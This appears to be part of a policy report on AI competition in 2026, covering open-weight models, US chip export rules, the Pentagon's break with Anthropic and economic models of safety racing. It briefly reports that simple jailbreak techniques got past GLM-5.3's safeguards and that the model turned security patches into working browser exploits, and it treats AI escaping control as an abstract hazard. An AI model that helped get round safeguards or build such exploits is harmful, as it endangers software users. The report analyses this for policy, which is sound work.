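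*How far behind are open models?* estimated that, across 17 tests, open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. The lag is probably smaller on public questions because developers can train on them or on similar ones. Buyers with unusual problems may therefore find that open models lag by more than the headline figures.

### How much people use them

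Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 percent of the activity on the routing service OpenRouter in July 2026, and American developers' models handled about 33 percent, according to Akimitsu. People who use a routing service want to compare models and switch easily, so they probably care more about price than a typical business does. The figures also compare countries more than they compare open and closed models, because Akimitsu gives the same 66 percent for all Chinese developers and the American share includes some open models.

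Activity is also a poor guide to income. If every Chinese model on OpenRouter cost 30 percent as much as an American one, the Chinese models' 66 percent share of activity would bring in less than 40 percent of spending. This helps explain why Chinese developers earn so little even though their models lead on the platform.

### Compute and the November 2026 chip rule

Developers that publish their model weights need chips as much as other developers do. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot suspended new Kimi subscriptions within three days of launching K3 because it could not meet demand. Users who run the model themselves also need a lot of hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips at one byte each.

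US export controls bar Nvidia's most advanced chips from China. Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Bloomberg obtained documents showing Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips inside the country. Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, 32 servers with the usual eight chips each hold 256 chips, while Anthropic rents more than 220,000 at Colossus 1 alone.

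Chinese developers could also use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round existing controls through such remote computing in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued it (BIS (2026)).

Suppliers now need a licence to export advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times as many at the end of 2025. Linked data centres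 count together, so a developer cannot avoid the rule by spreading its work across several sites on one network.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

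Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst-case forecast, made a week after the rule took effect. By the earlier calculation, yearly releases would raise Moonshot's average lag from about five months to eight, even if each model was still 64 days behind at release. With less compute, each model would probably be further behind than that.

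Z.AI has also delayed its next large model, GLM-5.5. One of the sources attributed the delay partly to better defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. But Z.AI has since released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. If so, better design can make up for some of the missing compute.

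The rule may let American developers charge high prices for longer, by delaying free alternatives, and rent chips that Chinese companies have to give up. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were already approaching American clients, and that the hourly price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November. The price may have fallen for other reasons, such as the general sell-off in AI shares.

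### Is an open model a better third developer?

The strongest argument for open models is that they limit the developer's market power. After Moonshot publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, raise the price or refuse a customer. Nobody could shut down Kimi K3 under an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, because copies are on machines Moonshot does not control. AISI lists other benefits, including private hosting, adapting a model to a particular task, and some kinds of safety research.

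But this independence covers only the models already published, because the developer still decides whether to publish the next one. Most companies would also struggle to run a model of K3's size themselves. China Money Network reported that in August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3, and wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue. If the talks succeed, customers would get their alternative to the leading developers from companies that own or invest in those developers.

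Governments could also restrict the companies that host open models. Kimi K3 set off a debate in the United States about banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Mozilla says the US government decided against a ban. A ban on hosting would have cut off most business customers, even with the model weights still available.

The main objection to publishing weights is that anyone can remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. Some published models have few safeguards in the first place. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple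 techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but outside evidence supports their concern. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

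Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same models. Whether that is enough depends on the kind of harm. A company can use an open model to find and fix flaws in its software, but it cannot fix people's vulnerability to a new disease in the same way. Open weights add to the risk when a single flawed model is enough to cause harm, because only a developer that keeps its weights private can correct a flaw or cut off a user after release.

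Restricting a closed model can be useful even if similar open models follow several months later. Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to similar models. Some people think the spread of open models has already made such caution pointless, as Uren (2026) argued about Mythos in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, but that seems too strong. The delay is still temporary, and a closed developer cannot extend it by being more careful.

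Open developers could also leave time for testing before they publish their weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October 2026 and published the weights in November. If outside testers had found something dangerous during those weeks, Moonshot could still have changed the model, restricted it or kept the weights private.

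## The Pentagon and Anthropic: what alternative suppliers do to a refusal

A developer can turn a customer away only if it keeps its model weights private. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models without two restrictions. The Pentagon turned to other developers and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the government did not dispute most of the facts she relied on.

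US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements of the same size that summer, so the Pentagon already had four suppliers.

Anthropic's terms for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Only the contract imposed these limits. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop uses that broke the terms.

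In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that surveillance could be lawful and still do great harm, because existing law dates from before AI made so much more of it possible.

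On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

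Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

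Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US military, so Hegseth's order, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing power and its cloud sales. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority for that part.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here" and attached new contract language. They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

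### What the other suppliers did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon's law and policy already reflected both principles. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier. Google accepted a similar term for Gemini in April.

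OpenAI's two principles sound much like Anthropic's two limits, but a limit that only repeats existing law adds little to an "any lawful use" term. Amodei's objection on surveillance was that existing law allows too much. In an internal memo that The Information published, he called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, but there is a real difference between a limit that restates the law and one that goes beyond it.

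OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, in a personal capacity, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Google still signed its deal the following month.

The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies also dropped Claude within days. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. It is less clear how many direct contracts ended. Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers later argued to Lin that nobody had yet terminated the company's federal contracts. Lin attributed this to her March order, which had restored the earlier position while the case continued.

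### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and petitions the federal appeals court in Washington |
| 26 March | Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocks the first designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors |
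| 8 April | The appeals court refuses to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The first law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin found that a company openly insisting on contract terms did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In its original justification, the Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The government stopped relying on that warning after Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it.

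The second law is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority read it to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

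The government cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

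Lin's account of the motive seems more convincing than the majority's, because Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology in the same posts that announced the measures.

But the appeals court was judging a different designation, and Anthropic would probably have lost the Pentagon's business for refusing the term even if Amodei had said nothing in public.

The two rulings let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from Defense Department work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). They do not let the government bar contractors from all other business with Anthropic. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

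Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the September ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

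### Protection from companies, or from the government?

Some people would say that having several suppliers protected the public, because no single company could dictate to an elected government. Others would say it made Anthropic's ethical limits worthless, because the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. The two sides disagree about whether the public has more to fear from an unaccountable company or from a government that misuses AI.

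The speed of OpenAI's deal supports the first claim. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, Amodei's opinion of surveillance law would have limited what the military could do, even though nobody elected him. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank that supports Trump's policies, Thayer (2026) objected to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

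Having several suppliers also helps with the risk that worried the appeals court. At the May hearing one judge called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. OpenAI or Google could also change how its next version behaves, whatever contract it had signed, and a second supplier protects the Pentagon against that better than an "any lawful use" term does.

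The Pentagon only had to stop buying from Anthropic to avoid being dictated to. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Most of the pressure therefore came from the threat to Anthropic's other business, and that threat had little to do with how many suppliers the Pentagon had.

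The government replied that ending its own contracts would still have left Claude in products it bought from other contractors. That is a reasonable argument for keeping Claude out of military work, but it does not justify making a company that sells boots to the army stop using Claude in its accounts department.

Good evidence also supports the second claim. Two of Anthropic's main rivals signed within about two months, and nothing made public suggests that the Pentagon gave up any planned use because of the refusal. Google had already dropped its pledge against AI for weapons, so Anthropic could not count on its rivals to keep their own limits. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in September, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being designated a security threat. If she is right, the ruling has made another refusal less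 likely.

But "worthless" goes too far, because the other models were not perfect substitutes. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". The Pentagon allowed itself six months to replace it, and Michael was still trying to make a deal after the designation. In April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, the Pentagon had a good outside option but not an equally good one:

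Cost of a refusal to the buyer = value of the refused model − value of the best model it can still get

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon for some task and the best willing rival's model is worth 90. Anthropic's refusal then leaves the Pentagon 10 worse off, plus the trouble of switching. That might be enough to get Anthropic a better contract, but it won't stop the Pentagon from doing the task.

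This matters most for Amodei's reliability argument. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets and the replacement is no better, Anthropic's refusal keeps Claude out of an accident but doesn't make an accident less likely. The refusal also made a private negotiation public. Voters and legislators learned what the Pentagon was asking for, and Altman had to explain where OpenAI stood on the same two uses.

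Anthropic could also afford to refuse because its revenue kept growing through the summer. Lin cautioned against reading much into the growth, because her March order had been protecting the company. A developer that had fewer private customers, or that waited longer for a court order, might have had to give in.

### One supplier, two suppliers or a common rule

Suppose each supplier independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing a particular use. The government is left without a willing supplier only if all of them refuse. The chance of that is 50 percent with one supplier, 25 percent with two, and about 3 percent with five.

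If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the Pentagon would have lost the full 100 from a refusal, but the government would also have had much more reason to force the company to comply. Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act even though he had alternatives. Without them, he might well have used it or pressed for the government to develop its own models. A sole supplier's refusal is therefore powerful only if the law protects it. A sole supplier that agreed to everything would be worse for anyone worried about surveillance, because the public would have no competitor's refusal to compare with its agreement.

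With two suppliers, the outcome would have depended on who the second one was. If it had been OpenAI, the Pentagon could have done almost exactly what it did, because it needed only one willing supplier. Anthropic would therefore have lost most of its power to block a use when the second developer arrived, and later developers would have reduced it less. Those later developers would still have helped the Pentagon get better models and lower prices, and protected it if OpenAI had later refused something too.

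Suppliers' decisions are not really independent, though. If the Pentagon punishes the first company to refuse, the others become more likely to agree. Staff at several companies could make refusal more likely by objecting together. The companies could also agree on common limits, but agreeing not to supply a customer on its preferred terms could expose competitors to the same antitrust suits as a joint slowdown.

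A law would avoid that problem. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "any lawful use" would no longer include it, and no developer could win the Pentagon's business by allowing it, however many suppliers there were. Elected legislators would have set the limit, so a company would not be dictating to an elected government.

Such a law would have to bind the Pentagon as well as its suppliers, since the Pentagon could run an open-weight model itself. Courts, inspectors and congressional committees with access to secret work would have to check compliance, because Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and other suppliers to classified networks may know just as little. Congress might also set weaker limits than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic could still insist on its own limits, but under the September ruling the Pentagon could again exclude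 it for doing so.

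## What economic models say about the number of developers and safety

Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon had less force because rivals were willing to do what it refused. Rivals can weaken a developer's caution in a similar way. Economists have built formal models of this race to the bottom to study how much safety each developer gives up for speed and what happens when another developer joins.

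In most of the models, a third developer makes a catastrophe more likely, while Musk's argument relies on the opposite. But this result depends on a few assumptions and reverses under some plausible alternatives. Nobody can test these models against real catastrophes, so they are mainly useful for working out which assumptions matter.

### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

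A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × se/μ. Against this, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety, the gain equals the cost:

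s = μ/(en)

Risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

More teams raise the risk because each has less to lose by cutting corners. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so its own carelessness seldom affects it, but skipping precautions still improves its chance of winning by as much as before. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. With e = 0.5, two teams take full precautions, and adding a third raises the risk from zero to 33 percent.

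Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows its own skill, and μ and e are both 1, the risk rises to 67 percent for two teams and 75 percent for three. A team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win unless it skimps on safety. If the teams also know one another's skill, the leader takes less care when its lead over the second team is smaller.

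There is an exception when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, adding a third team lowers the risk from 4.7 to 3.1 percent.

Some experimental evidence suggests that weak competitors take more risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose in each round between a safe step, which moves them forward by 1 and costs money, and an unsafe step, which moves them forward by 1.5 but adds to the risk of a later setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a race with the same kind of choice turned to unsafe steps when they fell behind. This is a bad sign for a third developer's safety, because a newcomer starts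 behind. But the setback in the game hits only the winner, so the game doesn't test how people treat a catastrophe that everyone would share.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

The teams in that model give up safety directly. In practice, a developer has to decide how to divide its chips and researchers between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. In the model, spending more resources on speed makes a developer more likely to reach AGI first, while spending more on safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more developers, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed.

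Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry has 120 units of resources, which developers split equally and spend on either safety or speed. With two developers, each has 60 units and spends half on safety, or 30. With three, each has 40 units and spends only 40 percent on safety, or 16. Adding the third developer raises total spending on speed from 60 to 72 units, and whichever developer finishes first has put about half as much safety work into its model.

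Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a developer can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of developers is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk is so high that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but developers race anyway. Dziuda explained in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a developer whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely warn about the technology and still spend billions on building it.

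Giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of disaster when AGI arrives only if the number of developers is below the critical number. Above that number, it raises the risk. The likely reason is that a developer with something to gain from AGI wants to survive to enjoy it, so it spends part of any extra resources on safety. A limit on chips could therefore make AI safer in a crowded field but more dangerous in a field of two or three. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This advice would be hard to apply because nobody knows whether today's five developers are above or below the critical number.

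The assumption of a fixed pool is more realistic during a chip shortage like the one in 2026 than over a longer period, when suppliers can build more.

### How much danger a developer will accept to save a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that every developer brings its own compute, and quantifies the result. The numbers are illustrative. Several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements about a scenario rather than measurements.

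The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts 5 percent of its compute into safety and divides the rest between research on stronger models and serving customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each ends up with a business worth B, and one also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Developers that finish earlier are more likely to win the prize.

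Going slower usually reduces the danger, because safety research has more time to produce results before the most powerful models arrive. Gan calls the hazard that one more month of delay would remove the value of a month. A developer keeps slowing down until that value falls to a certain hurdle, below which another month is not worth it. The hurdle comes from comparing what a developer gains and loses by finishing a month earlier than the others:

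- It gets its money sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate.
- Its odds of winning the prize improve, which is worth κ(N − 1)/N × Π/(Π + NB). N is the number of developers, and κ measures how much a head start helps.
- It adds only one Nth of the hazard that the whole industry would add by speeding up together.

Setting the gains equal to the added hazard and multiplying by N gives:

Hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

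If all the developers followed a common rule on pace, none would get a head start and they would count the whole hazard, so the hurdle would be just r.

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and Π at 3B. For three developers, the prize term is 7.5 × 2 × 3/(3 + 3) = 7.5, and adding 3 × 0.25 gives about 8.3 percent a month. A racing developer therefore rejects a month of delay if it would reduce cumulative hazard by less than about 8.3 percentage points, while an industry under a common rule would accept a month that reduced it by only 0.25 points.

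| Situation | Hurdle (percent a month) | Compute spent on research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 5.0 | 11 percent | 28 months | 53 percent |
| Three racing developers | 8.3 | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Four racing developers | 10.6 | 95 percent | 15 months | 81 percent |
| Three developers, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.75 | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
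| Common rule on pace | 0.25 | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

A fifth developer would not change the result, because four developers already spend as much on research as the model allows. Most of the danger comes from racing for the prize. If speed did not help to win it, three developers would slow down almost as much as they would under a common rule.

The row for three developers consists mostly of inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the worked example, assumed the 50 percent research share, and chose κ so that three developers would race at that pace. The model adds the comparison with other situations, but that is also sensitive to the inputs. Halving κ cuts the risk for three developers to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the risk to 81 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but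 the racing hurdle is only 1.7 percent a month. The direction of these effects seems more reliable than their size.

The model also assumes that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many developers there are. Three contribute a third of it each, and four contribute a quarter. This isolates the effect on incentives, but a fourth developer training its own models would presumably add some danger of its own. Gan therefore tries a version in which each developer's hazard stays the same, at a third of the original total:

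Hurdle = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB)

This gives about 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. After the third, each new developer makes the others slightly more careful. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five, because each additional developer adds to it.

One careful developer cannot do much by itself. If one of the three cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Rivals slow down in response to a small cut only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). With a prize of 3B, two developers meet this condition and three are exactly at the threshold. With four, the others would speed up instead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and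 find that rivals should slow down when one developer makes a convincing commitment to do so.

More safety work also helps less than one might expect. If all three developers had to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety instead of 5 percent, they would respond by raising research to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to slow the race.

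### If every developer published its findings

In Gan's model, developers slow down to the common pace without any rule if each immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. One developer's research then brings the finish closer for all of them equally, so speed no longer helps a developer win the prize. Each developer also stops underrating the danger, because its research raises the hazard for everyone by the same proportion as it saves time. Its hurdle falls to r, the same as under a common rule.

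Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private again has a reason to hurry. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read what a developer publishes.

Open-weight developers are far from this ideal because they usually keep their data and methods private. Even a four-month head start, about the current lag of open-weight models, multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 1.35 under Gan's value of κ.

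The model also leaves out two problems with publishing that are evident from the record of open-weight models. It covers only the danger that AI escapes its developers' control, not the danger that people misuse a published model. And it assumes that developers would be just as profitable after giving away their findings.

### Why a third developer might make the others more careful

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the third developer. In the model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but above some unknown threshold it destroys everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the least careful player's choice. If everyone survives, the players compete for a prize, and those with more powerful technology are more likely to win.

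A single player would take no risk, because it would win anyway. Two players have a reason to loosen their restrictions. With a third, loosening them slightly is less likely to decide who wins, so each player gains less from doing it. A player that does so still takes on as much risk as before, because a catastrophe would kill it no matter how many others also die. In an example where the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and looser restrictions help moderately, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7 percent risk of catastrophe with two players, 6.1 percent with three and 5.2 percent with four. If looser restrictions help ten times as much, the figures are 42, 39 and 35 percent.

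Polborn and Gan disagree less than they seem to. In Polborn's model, and in the version of Gan's where each developer's hazard stays the same, the incentive to take more risk changes with the number of developers according to the same formula:

(N − 1)/N² × prize/(1 + prize/N)

The prize is measured as a multiple of what each developer would lose in a catastrophe even if it had not won. If the prize is less than 1, developers are least careful when there are two of them, so adding a third makes everyone more careful. If the prize is between 1 and 5, they are least careful when there are three. Polborn assumes a prize of at most 1, and Gan assumes a prize of 3.

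The value of winning compared with surviving therefore matters a great deal. Polborn defends the assumption by noting that almost nobody would accept an even gamble between winning and the end of the world. That is surely true of most people, but a company concerned only with profit can lose no more than its own value, and leading the AI market might be worth several times its ordinary business. Developers may behave more like most people or more like such a company, depending on who runs them and how much those leaders believe in the danger.

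Polborn's result also assumes that the players reach the best equilibrium, which the figures above describe. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium in the model too, since a player gains nothing from caution if the others have none. The third player must also be no more eager to win than the other two, because the most eager player determines how much risk everybody takes. If the third player values the prize twice as highly as the others do, the risk in the first example rises from 6.7 to 11.1 percent instead of falling.

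### When companies wait for each other

Competition can also make companies too slow to release a product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two companies that can release an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. Private tests can miss a danger, but releasing the product shows whether it is safe. If one company releases first, the other can learn from the result without releasing its own product.

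Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product earns 1 in each of two periods if it is safe and costs its maker 5 if it is not, after which the company withdraws it. There is a 20 percent chance that it is unsafe, and the two companies' products are so similar that both are safe or neither is. If both companies release at once, they share the market, and each can expect:

½ × (0.8 − 0.2 × 5) + ½ × 0.8 = 0.3

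If one company waits, it releases its product in the second period only if the other company's product was safe, which has a probability of 0.8. If the company that waits gets 40 percent of the market, its expected value is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so waiting is better than releasing immediately. If latecomers get only 30 percent, the expected value of waiting is 0.24, and both companies release immediately.

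A large advantage for the first company therefore leads to a race to the bottom, and a small one can lead to too little early release. Choi and colleagues call the second problem "insufficient entry", where "entry" means releasing a product, not the arrival of a new developer. As the product becomes more likely to be unsafe, the companies go from releasing too early to releasing too little, and finally to not releasing at all in the first period. At that stage, they would also choose to wait if they cooperated.

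The model has only two companies, so we can't use it directly to predict the effect of a third. Another developer could provide useful information by releasing a product first, or could make the others afraid of missing out. The model is also about mistakes that a company can undo. A company can easily withdraw a faulty chatbot, but it can't withdraw published weights or an AI that has already escaped control.

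### When rivals can keep to a slower pace

In Gan's and Polborn's models, each developer makes one choice and cannot react to the others, whereas real developers watch each other. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two companies could keep to a slower pace without an enforceable agreement. Each company can change its speed to anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A catastrophe is possible only while the leading company is ahead of safety research. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

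If the hazard is constant whenever a company is ahead of safety research, the result depends on two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both companies get when both race. If the hazard is below this cutoff, they prefer to accept it. The upper cutoff is what a company gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is above this cutoff, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even if the rival doesn't. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the companies can sustain a slower pace at much lower levels of danger.

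In contrast to the previous model, Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that greater danger does not make restraint easier. If a company expects its rival to release a dangerous AI if it does not do so itself, waiting will not make a catastrophe less likely. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect the company's decision, which depends only on the prize for being first. Tan proposes making companies liable for the harm they cause, or making the winner share the prize.

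The disagreement is about how a rival would respond if a company slowed down. If the rival would continue regardless, Tan is right that more danger will not stop the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival may slow down too, so a company can reduce the danger by slowing down. The public comments of Hassabis and Amodei fit the middle case, where both outcomes are possible, although they give up nothing by saying they would pause.

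Keeping to a slower pace also depends on companies noticing quickly when a rival speeds up. If a company can hide its progress for a time L, it can gain a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts. In the middle case, the slower pace lasts only if L is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten L.

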